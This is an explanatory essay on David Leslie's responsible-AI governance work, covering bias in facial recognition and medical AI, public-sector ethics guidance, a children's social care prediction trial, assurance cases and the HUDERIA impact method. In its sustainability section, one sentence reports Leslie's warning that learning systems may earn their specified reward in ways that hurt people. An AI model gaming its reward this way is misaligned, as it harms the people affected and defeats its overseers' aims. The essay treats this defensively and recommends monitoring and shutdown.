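# David Leslie on responsible AI governance and existential-risk narratives

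## Who is David Leslie, and what ideas does his work rest on?

David Leslie is Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London. He studies responsible AI governance, the rules, records and discussions through which an organisation decides whether and how to build an AI system and who answers for the result. He wrote the UK government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and he has advised the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, on assessing the effects of AI. He also criticises existential-risk narratives, which centre AI policy on the danger that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit humanity's future. Leslie thinks these narratives draw attention away from who controls AI and whom it harms now.

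Leslie came to AI from moral and political thought. According to his Queen Mary University of London staff profile, *Professor David Leslie*, he taught social studies at Harvard, where he won more than a dozen teaching awards, and also taught in Yale's programme in Ethics, Politics and Economics and at Princeton's University Center for Human Values. At Princeton he joined a 2017–2018 research collaboration on ethical dilemmas in AI governance. He then joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and became its Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. His 2025 SXSW London speaker biography, *David Leslie*, also lists him as a member of the UNESCO expert group that steers the agency's recommendation on AI ethics.

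### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

The institute where Leslie did most of this work has since changed direction. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to tell its leaders to put defence and security first, and made further government funding depend on it. The BBC reported in *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* that staff had sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission warning that the institute could collapse, and that the chief executive, Jean Innes, had resigned. At the end of 2024, 93 staff had already signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership, and a funders' review that year had called for changes in governance.

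The institute accepted the new priorities. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would close, complete or spin out "a significant number of projects" that did not fit them, but would continue its work on health and the environment. In 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds the institute, pressed for further change. Its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that by 30 November 2026 reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money.

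In November 2025, after the Alan Turing Institute had announced its change of direction, Leslie's Queen Mary profile still listed both his chair and his post at the institute. A year later, the chair is the safer description of his position. An October 2026 job advertisement in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists the mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, and does not mention ethics. The advertisement may not cover every team, so it does not show that the ethics group has closed or that Leslie has left it.

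### Discourse ethics and dignity

Most of Leslie's positions follow from discourse ethics, the view that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free and equal discussion. The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel developed this view. Leslie (2020) gave his own version in *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation*, in an appendix on the history of modern science.

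His argument starts from uncertainty. Once early modern scientists stopped appealing to divine command or a fixed cosmic order, nobody had the authority to settle a question for good. A claim stood only as long as it survived questioning, so anyone who made one had to give reasons to anyone who asked. Asking for reasons makes sense only among people who treat one another as responsible, who may all speak, and who face no coercion. If the community shuts out someone with a relevant objection, its conclusion is less justified. Leslie infers that inquiry requires equal respect, and that scientists commit themselves to it simply by taking part. He finds the same commitments in democracy.

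Historians will object that real science excluded most of humanity for most of its existence. Leslie concedes in a footnote that he has left power and politics aside, and replies that critics need the norm before they can say what went wrong. That seems right, but the gap between inquiry and policy is wider. Wanting the truth gives a physicist a reason to hear every objection to a theory, but a ministry trying to shorten queues has no comparable reason to hear every applicant. To extend the norm from inquiry to policy, Leslie needs the moral premise that people are owed reasons for what others do to them.

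Human dignity is a foundation of Leslie's work. In the COVID-19 paper, respecting people's dignity means securing their ability to make free and informed decisions about their own lives, their power to express themselves and their right to be heard. These are largely what a person needs to join a discussion. Because Leslie thinks a plural society has no doctrine that everyone shares, he grounds them in responses to past injuries. Human rights law responded to the genocides of the mid-twentieth century, and bioethics responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which researchers used Black Americans as subjects without their knowledge or consent. Human rights and data protection law also limit what any deliberation may decide.

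Passport photo checks illustrate how this differs from maximising a score. The UK Home Office runs an online service that checks whether an uploaded photo is good enough. In an invented example, 900 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people apply, all with acceptable photos. Checker A wrongly rejects 1 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, which makes 29 rejections. Checker B wrongly rejects 3 percent of both, which makes 30. An official who maximises overall accuracy would choose A. Under the other approach, the choice must be one that all 1,000 applicants could accept in a free and equal discussion. The darker-skinned applicants could object that A rejects seventeen more of them so that eighteen more lighter-skinned applicants get through, and it is hard to see how the official could answer them.

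Minimising the error rate of the worst-served group would also have picked B, so an engineer might answer that the score was badly chosen. But discussion also gives people a say over the score itself and lets them raise complaints that no score contained. In 2020 Elaine Owusu, a Black applicant, received a message from the real service saying that her mouth looked open and suggesting that there might be a medical reason. People who saw the message were angrier about the insult than the delay. Applicants might also prefer something the official never offered, such as a staffed alternative or no launch until the fault is fixed. However, discussion takes time, some of those affected never turn up, and people may go on disagreeing. Leslie admits that no formula settles such trade-offs in advance, so someone still has the power to decide when the discussion ends.

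### Data science as a social practice

In *The Arc of the Data Scientific Universe*, Leslie (2021) applies this outlook to data science. The essay comments on an article by the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, who had urged data scientists to give up "the myth of neutrality". Leslie goes back to the American sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942, with Nazi pseudoscience in mind, described four norms of science. Universalism means that a claim faces the same impersonal tests whoever makes it. Communism means that findings belong to the community. The other two are organised scepticism and disinterestedness.

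Leslie keeps Merton's link between science and democratic life but revises much of the rest of his account. Merton modelled his impersonal tests on the exact sciences. He was influenced by the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a statement has meaning only if logic or observation can establish it. Leslie argues that judging all methods by the standards of one family is itself a kind of partiality. For example, a pandemic model built from case counts alone leaves out the crowded housing and unavoidable work that explain why some groups fall ill more often. He calls his alternative "situated universalism", in which researchers from many disciplines work on a common problem while staying aware of their own standpoints.

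He makes a similar point about data. *Datum* is Latin for "what is given", but people decide what to collect, how and for what purpose. He takes the idea of "strong objectivity" from the philosopher Sandra Harding, who argues that researchers know more when they examine their own position and bring in people whom research usually leaves out. Including these people is therefore fair and also improves the knowledge. His last revision draws on the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Inquiry continues after any inquirer dies, so the interests it serves cannot be limited to those of one group or generation. Leslie extends them to the whole biosphere.

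The essay's boldest claim is that good data science is good *because* it serves the social good, so it can't succeed in practice without justice and participation. This is doubtful as an empirical claim, because a surveillance system may work very well for the people who run it. Leslie's own case against facial recognition depends on that possibility. He could reply that "good" data science already includes inclusion and public purpose, but that would make the claim a definition. The more modest claim that teams make avoidable mistakes when they ignore the people in their data has better evidence.

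Leslie does not think the good outcome is inevitable. He ends by asking whether the current arrangement of data, computing power and funding allows publicly minded research at all. He is thinking mainly of the large technology companies, though the pressure on the Turing Institute came from a government.

### The harms he studied first

In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, Leslie (2020) traces the bias back to photographic film, which manufacturers balanced for light skin. Into the 1990s, Kodak calibrated colour against the "Shirley card", a picture of a white woman. The preference for light skin carried over into software. Of eight prominent public collections of face images, six contained more men than women, and in six, more than 80 percent of the faces were light-skinned. A model trained on such a collection has fewer examples of other faces to learn from, and testing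 it on the same collection will not reveal the problem.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru exposed racial and gender disparities in facial analysis software in 2018 by building a test set balanced by gender and skin type. Microsoft's system had an overall error rate of 6.3 percent, but the rate was 0 percent for light-skinned men and 20.8 percent for dark-skinned women. These figures measure how often the software got a person's gender wrong, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. For matching, the better evidence in the report is a series of studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found racial and gender disparities in widely used algorithms between 2002 and 2019.

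False facial recognition matches had already led police to jail people. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters because software had matched him to grainy shop footage, and they held him for thirty hours. Leslie separates two wrongs in cases like this. The first is distributive, because a group gets fewer of the benefits and more of the burdens. The second is a failure of recognition, in which people are treated as if their identity counted for less. He also describes a "gateway attitude", the complacency that lets an organisation deploy a system it knows has faults. For example, the Home Office launched its passport photo checker because it judged overall performance sufficient, even though its own user research had shown that the checker worked less well for ethnic minorities.

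Accuracy has improved a lot since then. In the American institute's ongoing tests, the leading algorithms now miss well under 1 percent of true matches between good-quality photographs. Poor images are still harder to match, and false matches are still more common for some groups than for others. The Home Office acknowledged in December 2025 that the software police use to search the UK's national database returned wrong matches more often for Black and Asian people than for white people.

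Leslie thinks that even if facial recognition were equally accurate for everyone, the question of whether anyone should build it would remain. He argues that people who debate how to repair the technology take its existence for granted and skip this question. A network of cameras that recognised everyone equally well would still end anonymity in public and could frighten people away from protests. Software meant to read emotions has a further defect, since a smile may show politeness rather than happiness. He also imagines a "prediction society" in which systems anticipate and steer behaviour so closely that deviation disappears. He offers this as a cautionary tale. It is much more speculative than his other arguments, and the one about protest does not depend on it. Leslie does not call for a general ban himself. He wants the people affected to decide, and in the meantime he asks for audit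 trails, public information and clear lines of responsibility.

The pandemic raised the same problems under time pressure. An early review of 31 COVID-19 prediction models had found all of them at high risk of statistical bias, often because the patients in the data did not represent the people on whom doctors would use the model. The COVID-19 paper responds with five steps:

1. Practise open science and share data responsibly, protecting the people in the data and the researchers in poorer countries who collect it.
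2. Consider the context of a project, anticipate its impacts, reflect on its purposes, engage the people affected, and act on what comes out.
3. Adopt shared ethical principles as a vocabulary for weighing values that conflict.
4. Earn public trust through transparency, accountability and consent.
5. Make innovation equitable and protect vulnerable people.

Some designers of contact-tracing apps wanted phones to detect contacts, calculate risk and send alerts without any health official involved, so that no government could misuse the data. Leslie took the danger of surveillance seriously but thought that full automation gave up too much. Bluetooth cannot detect a wall between two people, a short meeting in an unventilated room may be risky even if it falls below the app's thresholds, and an automated order to quarantine comes without reasons. He preferred apps that support human contact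 tracers. His case depends on the public trusting the health authority with data, though, and he acknowledges that no such culture of trust exists. Creating it is the task of his fourth step. Leslie was not dismissing catastrophe in 2020, since he opened the paper with the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 fear that technology might destroy the species and counted autonomous weapons among the "very real dangers to the future of life itself".

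In *Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?*, a 2021 analysis for the medical journal *BMJ*, Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues traced three ways bias enters medical AI. The records may already be biased. If doctors write dismissive notes about some patients, software that reads those notes for symptoms will pick up that bias. Some groups may also be missing from the data, because people with little access to care leave few health records and people without smartphones leave no app data. Finally, bias may come from choices about how the AI is designed and used.

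A commercial tool in the United States illustrates the third route. Its makers wanted to predict which patients were sickest and used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients, who on average faced greater barriers to care and had less reason to trust it, had lower costs at the same level of illness, so the tool rated them healthier than they were. More data would not have fixed this, because the model was accurately predicting costs instead of illness.

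Removing race from the data doesn't always solve the problem either. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that vary with skin tone, and a model cannot correct for that if nobody recorded skin tone. Commercial spirometers, which measure lung function, have the opposite problem because they apply a "race correction" that risks treating the effects of living conditions as biology. Leslie and colleagues therefore ask for clinical and social knowledge at every stage. Their paper uses documented examples to show how harm can arise. It does not measure how much harm AI added during the pandemic, which was hardly possible in early 2021.

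### What scientific discovery requires

Leslie (2025), in *Does the sun rise for ChatGPT?*, turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training. He objects to "magical thinking" among scientists about artificial general intelligence and proposes a deflationary view, in which AI systems are instruments in research that people carry out. The systems can search spaces too large for a human to examine and pick out patterns in complex biological and physical data, but he holds that discovery takes place in communication among researchers, who interpret, criticise and decide what matters. Leslie fears that scientists who rely on the tools without reflection will damage the ethos of science and give up some of their agency.

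This makes one claim about what AI can produce and another about what understanding is, and recent results in mathematics affect the two claims differently.

In producing mathematical results, AI now looks like more than a search tool. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, judged the solution to be "from The Book", Erdős's name for an imagined collection of the most beautiful proofs. Leslie can fairly insist that people still posed the problem and had reasons to care about it, but that is a much smaller share of the work than the word "instrument" implies. However, he is writing about the natural and applied sciences, and one proof is weak evidence of what AI can find there.

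The claim about understanding is harder to test. Leslie's 2021 essay draws on philosophers who hold that explanation requires a theory, a phenomenon and someone who grasps how the two fit. Astronomers know the forces at work in a galaxy and can simulate them closely, but understanding how galaxies evolve also means seeing which pathways lead to which structures and why. Solved problems cannot refute this view, because a theorem might be proved and checked by computer before anyone sees why it holds.

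An expert such as Lichtman can learn from a proof whether or not the model that produced it understood anything, so AI need not leave people understanding less. Some philosophers of science go further and define discovery as closing a gap in knowledge, without requiring whoever closes it to be aware. AI already makes discoveries by that definition but not by Leslie's, and better models will not settle the difference. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted a long argument because experts may find it harder than people expect to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI.

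## What does his guidance tell public bodies to do when they use AI?

In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, Leslie (2019) advises government departments to first decide whether they should build an AI system, then work out how, and to record their reasons at every stage.

A model that flags children at risk illustrates the method. When a teacher or neighbour contacts a council about a child, a social worker decides whether to investigate, offer help or close the case. Software trained on past cases could estimate how likely the new case is to escalate, which usually means that the child goes on a child protection plan or enters care, and flag the riskiest cases for the social worker. In 2020, the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care commissioned Leslie and researchers at Oxford to review the ethics of this idea, and built and tested its own models.

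### Deciding whether to build it

Leslie starts with six harms. AI systems can discriminate, leave people with nobody to hold to account, produce results that nobody can explain, invade privacy, weaken human contact, or work badly. The child-risk model could do all six. For example, poorer families use more public services and so leave more records, which could make them look riskier than families who pay for private help with the same problems. A bad model also uses money that could have paid for social workers.

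He offers four values for judging whether a project is ethically permissible. "Respect" covers people's dignity and their ability to run their own lives, and "Connect" covers honest dialogue and human relationships. "Care" covers looking after everyone's wellbeing, and "Protect" covers equality, justice and the public interest. The values can conflict. Warning early about a child in danger serves Care, but combing through the records of families who have done nothing wrong goes against Respect. Leslie does not rank the values. The team has to discuss the trade-off, as his discourse ethics would suggest.

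The team writes up this discussion in a stakeholder impact assessment. It completes the first version before building anything, then revisits it before launch and at intervals afterwards. If the project will have significant effects, the team opens the first version to public comment. In the assessment, the team has to state who the system will affect, which of those people are most vulnerable, and whether the outcome the model predicts is a reasonable stand-in for what the public body cares about.

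This last point is a serious problem for the child-risk model. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) ask whether entering care within six months of a visit is a reasonable proxy for being "at risk". The proxy records what the council did, which may differ from what happened to the child. If a council overlooked a neglected child, the data will label that child as safe, and the model will learn to rate similar children as safe. The American healthcare tool that used costs as a proxy for illness had the same fault.

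Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, drew on a roundtable of 31 people and a workshop with ten family members who had experience of the system. They separated the question of whether councils should use machine learning models at all from the question of how to build them well. Austerity, unprepared organisations and staff, and existing cycles of poverty and discrimination could make even a well-built model unjustifiable. A council that is short of money might use the model's scores to ration help. The review gave no general answer on whether councils should use these models, so a council that wants one can declare itself ready. As an alternative, it recommended using the data to study why families come to need social care.

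### Making it fair and safe

If the project goes ahead, Leslie says it should follow four principles: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. The system should be fair and sustainable, while accountability and transparency allow people to check that it is.

His minimum standard of fairness is that a system must not harm people through bias or discrimination. It has four parts:

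- Data fairness: the team trains and tests the model on representative, relevant, accurate and up-to-date data.
- Design fairness: the model contains no unreasonable or morally objectionable variables or inferences, including hidden ones such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity.
- Outcome fairness: the results do not have discriminatory or inequitable effects on people's lives.
- Implementation fairness: the staff who use the model have enough training to do so responsibly and without bias.

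One of the strictest rules in the guidance concerns design fairness. If a model of people's behaviour or circumstances is too complex for anyone to check its inferences for discrimination, the team should choose a more transparent one.

Outcome fairness is harder to specify because researchers have defined it mathematically in several ways, six of which Leslie lists. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. True positive parity requires it to identify the same share of each group's cases that escalate, and false positive parity requires the rate of wrong flags to be the same for each group. Positive predictive value parity requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct for children in every group. The other two definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly, and counterfactual fairness means the result would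 have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group.

These definitions conflict. Suppose the model screens 1,000 children from each of two ethnic groups, and 100 cases in group A and 50 in group B escalate. The model catches half of the escalating cases in each group and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other children, so both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It flags 68 children in group A, 18 of them wrongly, and 44 in group B, 19 of them wrongly. A flag is wrong 26 percent of the time for group A and 43 percent of the time for group B, and the model also flags more children in group A. As long as the groups escalate at different rates, no model that does better than guessing can satisfy all four group definitions.

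Leslie leaves the choice of definition to the team, but tells them to pick one that suits the case and to publish a plain-language statement of it for the people affected. For the child-risk model, that means deciding how to distribute its errors, both missed children and unjustified investigations, which is a moral decision rather than a technical one.

Implementation fairness concerns how staff respond to a system's results. They may trust a system too much and stop noticing its mistakes, or distrust it so much that they ignore useful evidence. A social worker might drop a well-founded worry because the model gave the case a low score.

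Sustainability covers a system's long-term effects on society and its technical safety, which has four goals. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right. Reliability means the system behaves as its designers intended. Security means it protects its data and keeps running under attack, and robustness means it keeps working under harsh conditions, such as user mistakes or corrupted data.

A very poor model can still have a high accuracy score, as the companion trial illustrates. What Works built models for four English local authorities and tested them on past cases whose outcomes it already knew. On average they missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. If a model with those error rates screened 1,000 cases, of which 50 would escalate,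 it would find 10 of the 50 and wrongly flag another 15 children. Its 55 mistakes would give it 94.5 percent accuracy, while a model that never flagged anyone would score 95 percent. Leslie therefore recommends precision and recall for rare events. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 percent, and recall is the share of at-risk children the model finds, here 20 percent.

Leslie also warns that a model's accuracy can decline as the world changes. In the trial, adding the text of social workers' reports did not reliably help. Michael Sanders, who ran What Works and co-wrote the study, thought that changes in staff, computer systems and ways of working had probably made the text a poor guide to later cases. Leslie further warns that systems that learn by trial and error may find a way to earn the reward their designers specified that hurts people. He therefore recommends simulations,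 monitoring and a way for humans to override the system or shut it down.

### Recording and explaining decisions

Under process-based governance, the team records how it applies these principles in a single process log. For each check or decision, it writes down who is responsible, at which stage they act, when they must look again and how they will document what they did. For the child-risk model, the team might record that an analyst checked which families were missing from the records, that a social work manager approved the definition of escalation, and that both must repeat the exercise six months after launch. If something goes wrong, an auditor can trace the decision to a person. The team can show different parts of the log to different readers, so it need not publish confidential records.

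People also need an explanation of the particular decision that affected them, such as a council's refusal to help a mother with her son after a model gave the case a low score. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, worked with the Turing Institute on guidance called *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which identifies six types of explanation.

| Type of explanation | What the mother would learn |
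|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the refusal in plain language, such as few earlier contacts with the council and no reported absences from school |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the model, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which records the council used in her case, and how |
| Fairness | What the council did to prevent bias, and whether it treated her equitably |
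| Safety and performance | What the council did to make the model accurate, reliable, secure and robust |
| Impact | How the council considered and monitors the effects of such decisions on families |

The rationale might sound sensible to a mother. The performance explanation could be more useful to her, because learning that the model missed four in five at-risk children would give her a strong reason to demand a review.

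The guidance is advice on good practice, and *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that it is not a statutory code. In July 2026 the ICO's website still listed the guidance as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), the ICO published separate draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026. Consultation closed on 29 May. The draft concerns decisions that software makes entirely by itself, so it would probably not cover a flag that a social worker weighs before deciding.

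### An assurance case for the model

A process log may contain hundreds of documents without showing that a system is acceptable, so Burr and Leslie add an argument that connects the documents. They borrow this method from safety engineering, where the makers of aircraft or nuclear plants write an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system has a stated property such as safety. Researchers at the University of York developed a standard notation for these arguments in the 1990s. Engineers outline the argument first, develop it as they design the system, and complete it with evidence from testing and use.

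Ethical assurance extends the method to goals such as fairness. A power station can meet its own technical safety standards and still pollute the area around it, so Burr and Leslie want the case to cover ethical goals too. They also want the people affected to help write it.

An ethical assurance case has four elements. The top-level goal names the system, the setting and the ethical aim. The claims below it are about the project and the system, and together they would show that the team has met the goal. Evidence supports the claims, and a warrant explains why the evidence is relevant. For example, a knock is evidence that your friend is at the door only if you were expecting your friend at that time, and that expectation is the warrant. In the same way, a test result supports a claim of fairness only if the team can justify its choice of test.

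The claims cover the whole life of a project. Design runs from planning and defining the problem to collecting and analysing data. Development includes preparing the data and choosing, training, testing and documenting the model. Deployment includes installing the system, training its users, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it.

For the child-risk model, the goal might be that social workers who use it when a new case arrives protect more children at risk while treating families fairly. A short case for that goal, using the evidence from 2020, would look like this:

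| Claim | Stage | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation is a reasonable stand-in for risk | Defining the problem | Practitioners in the four authorities chose the outcomes | Weakly, because escalation records what councils decided |
| The records are good enough | Collecting and analysing data | Three to seven years of council data | Doubtful |
| The model finds most at-risk children and its flags are usually right | Testing | It missed four in five, and six in ten flags were wrong | No |
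| Errors do not fall more heavily on some groups | Testing and documentation | Average error rates for all children | Not shown, because averages can hide differences between groups |
| Social workers use the flags well | User training and monitoring | A poll of 129 social workers, but no live use | Not shown |

The third claim alone defeats the case, because a model that misses most of the children it should find cannot meet the goal. The data are also a problem. Lisa Holmes, who co-wrote the ethics review, told Community Care that councils had to answer basic questions about the quality of their records before anyone built models on them. Social workers showed little enthusiasm. Only 26 percent of those polled supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help, and 34 percent thought councils should not use the technology at all.

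The trial also shows why the warrant matters. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers decided in advance to count a model as successful if its average precision exceeded 0.65. Average precision measures how well a model puts the cases that escalate at the top of its list. None of the 24 models passed. Ten of them exceeded 0.65 on another common measure, the area under the curve, but mainly because they recognised the many children who were not at risk. A developer who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported ten successes without falsifying any data.

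The researchers did not conclude that machine learning can never work in children's social care. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, and current language models can read case notes much better than the techniques of 2020 could. A new trial might therefore turn out differently, but reading the notes better would not fix a proxy that records what councils did instead of what happened to the child.

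### The workbooks and who uses the guidance

The Turing Institute revised the 2019 guidance between 2021 and 2023 and turned it into eight workbooks. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) kept the four values and process-based governance but replaced the four principles with six: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. This gave more prominence to safety, which had been part of sustainability, and to data quality, which had been part of fairness. Civil servants now learn the method in workshops led by trained colleagues and built around invented cases in fields such as policing, healthcare and education. The explainability workshop uses a case from social care. The Turing Commons, a free online collection, adds guidebooks, activities and case studies, and one of its courses teaches the six types of explanation.

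The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a version of the guidance prepared for the Department for Business and Trade, is the clearest evidence of uptake. The department wanted clearer control over its use of AI after advice from government auditors and the arrival of large language models. It received templates for the process log, a bias self-assessment and a tool for buying AI from suppliers. The institute, the University of York and a government technology unit have also turned Burr and Leslie's method into an open-source platform for building assurance cases, which the University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) describes.

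Leslie's influence on general government policy is harder to trace. In December 2025 the government published a new Data and AI Ethics Framework with a self-assessment tool, after collecting feedback from more than 100 users and consulting the Turing Institute, among others. Data in government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025), which announced the framework, quotes Leslie praising it. The framework added safety, privacy, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the earlier principles of fairness, accountability and transparency. That brings it closer to Leslie's list, but many other AI ethics frameworks contain the same principles.

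Officials commissioned, consulted and recommended the work, but this evidence does not show that a public body changed or abandoned a system because of it. Hackney Council dropped a commercial child-risk system in late 2019 because it did not "realise the expected benefits", but that was before the ethics review came out.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to the guidance is that nobody has to follow it. Leslie points out that fairness, transparency and accountability are already legal duties when a system processes personal data. The ethics review went further and made a national mandate for responsible design and use its first recommendation. Burr and Leslie suggest that regulators could require the assessments that supply evidence for an assurance case, and that contracts could make each supplier legally responsible for its claims. These proposals are sensible, but the objection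 still holds because the guidance itself lacks the enforcement they would add.

Critics can also argue that paperwork will replace judgement. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers because writing it had become a "tick-box" exercise. Burr and Leslie blame the organisation's culture. They answer that a team which starts its argument at the planning stage has to think as it goes, and that low-risk projects need only a light version. But if every failure is blamed on a bad culture, no failure can count as evidence against the method. They admit that the evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer is inconclusive, partly because disasters are rare. They also feared that automation would produce many documents with little thought behind them, and language models have since made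 such documents very easy to write.

Finally, the developer argues its own case and chooses much of the evidence. Burr and Leslie reply that publishing the argument lets outsiders find the gaps, and that independent auditors could examine evidence too sensitive to publish. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom they cite, holds that trust depends on being able to check one another's claims. But families under investigation by social services rarely have the time or expertise to check a technical argument. The trial suggests a more practical safeguard, which is to set the pass mark in advance and publish the results even if the models fail. What Works did this with models it had built itself, and also promised to release its code.

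## What did his work on human rights and data justice produce?

Leslie's 2019 guidance had no legal force, but later that year the Council of Europe began to consider a binding treaty on AI. His team at the Turing Institute designed a method to accompany the treaty, for assessing how an AI system could affect people's rights. In 2024 the states adopted a looser, voluntary version of the method, called HUDERIA. Separate work on data justice, which judges the collection and use of data by its effects on power, equity and participation, produced six themes for questioning a project.

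### From the primer to the adopted method

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's governments set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework was feasible. In its feasibility study, adopted in December 2020, the committee concluded that existing law did not protect people well enough and proposed nine principles for a new framework. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) wrote a primer, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, that explained the study to readers without a technical background so that more people could respond to the consultation.

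The committee had also outlined an impact assessment for AI and needed someone to make it usable. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) turned the outline into a full procedure with questions, forms and a scoring rule. They called it HUDERAF, submitted it in September 2021 and published it in early 2022.

Leslie sat on CAHAI's Bureau, its elected steering group, and presented the 355-page document to the committee's policy group in October 2021. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) records that the group "took note" of the document. Officials had made clear that nobody expected the group to adopt it. At the same meeting, some delegations wanted each country to define its own impact assessment, but most disagreed.

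The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI. Leslie became its specialist adviser in 2022, according to SXSW London, and led the writing of HUDERIA. The committee adopted the text on 28 November 2024 as the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which credits the Turing Institute with the original proposal. So the design is largely his team's, but the states decided how much of it to keep and what status to give it.

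### How HUDERIA works

Suppose a national welfare agency wants software that scores benefit claims for likely fraud. When the software flags a claim, the agency stops the payment while an official investigates. Under HUDERIA, the agency would go through four steps.

The first is a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA. The team describes the system, its data and the people it will affect, then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely. For example, many claimants are poor or disabled, and past investigators may have targeted some neighbourhoods more than others. The team then lists the possible harms and grades each one on four variables:

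- Scale: how serious the harm would be.
- Scope: how many people it would affect, which groups they belong to, and for how long.
- Reversibility: how far people could get back to the situation they were in before, or an equivalent one.
- Probability: how likely the harm is.

Scale, scope and reversibility make up the severity of the harm. The analysis ends with a triage, in which the team decides whether to abandon the system, stop assessing it because the risks are minor, or continue. HUDERIA includes "zero questions" to help the team decide, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better. For example, the agency might find that a phone call clears up most suspicious claims.

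The next step is stakeholder engagement. The team works out which groups have the most at stake and the least influence. Its members then consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice, which HUDERIA calls "positionality reflection". For example, engineers on good salaries may not realise what a fortnight without benefits does to a family. The team then decides what it wants from the engagement, chooses a method and carries it out.

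In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen and grades it again using what it has learned. It also considers cumulative effects. For example, if the housing office used a similar system, a claimant could lose both income and a home because of one mistaken flag.

The last step is a mitigation plan, which ranks remedies by preference. The best option is to avoid the harm, for example by continuing to pay claimants until an official confirms fraud. Otherwise the agency should mitigate the harm, perhaps by having a second official check each flag before any payment stops. If people have already lost money, the agency should restore their position with back payments and compensate them for what it cannot restore. The plan also names who is responsible for each measure. The team repeats the assessment when the system, the law or the affected population changes.

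### Scoring the fraud-detection system

The 2024 text does not tell teams how to combine the four variables. HUDERAF had a formula for the first stage:

*risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood*

Gravity, the proposal's term for scale, is scored 1 for a minor or moderate harm, 2 for a serious one, 3 for a critical one, and 4 for a catastrophic one, such as loss of life. Likelihood is scored from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 above that. A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. Reversibility is assessed only later, when affected people can help to judge it.

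If the fraud-detection system affects 400,000 people, the team might score three of its possible harms as follows.

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Total | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants lose income they need | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| The system wrongly flags some ethnic groups more often | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 | High |
| Claimants cannot effectively challenge a flag | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |

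The highest total determines how much work the whole project needs. At 7.5, the agency should manage every risk thoroughly and share decisions with claimants or hand some over to them. One option is a citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 people deliberate for two to seven days. The moderate score depends on the harm being unlikely, so the agency also has to check that assumption with experts and affected people.

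These totals vary with the assessor's judgement. A manager who thinks wrongful suspensions are unlikely would score the lost income at 5.5, which is moderate. A colleague who thinks losing benefits could lead to someone's death would raise the gravity to 4 and the total to 8.5, which is very high. The agency would then have to ask whether any safeguards could make the system acceptable. Under HUDERAF, teams must assume the worst case for gravity, so the colleague has the better argument. Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be coarse, but say the scores are provisional and only guide the discussions that follow.

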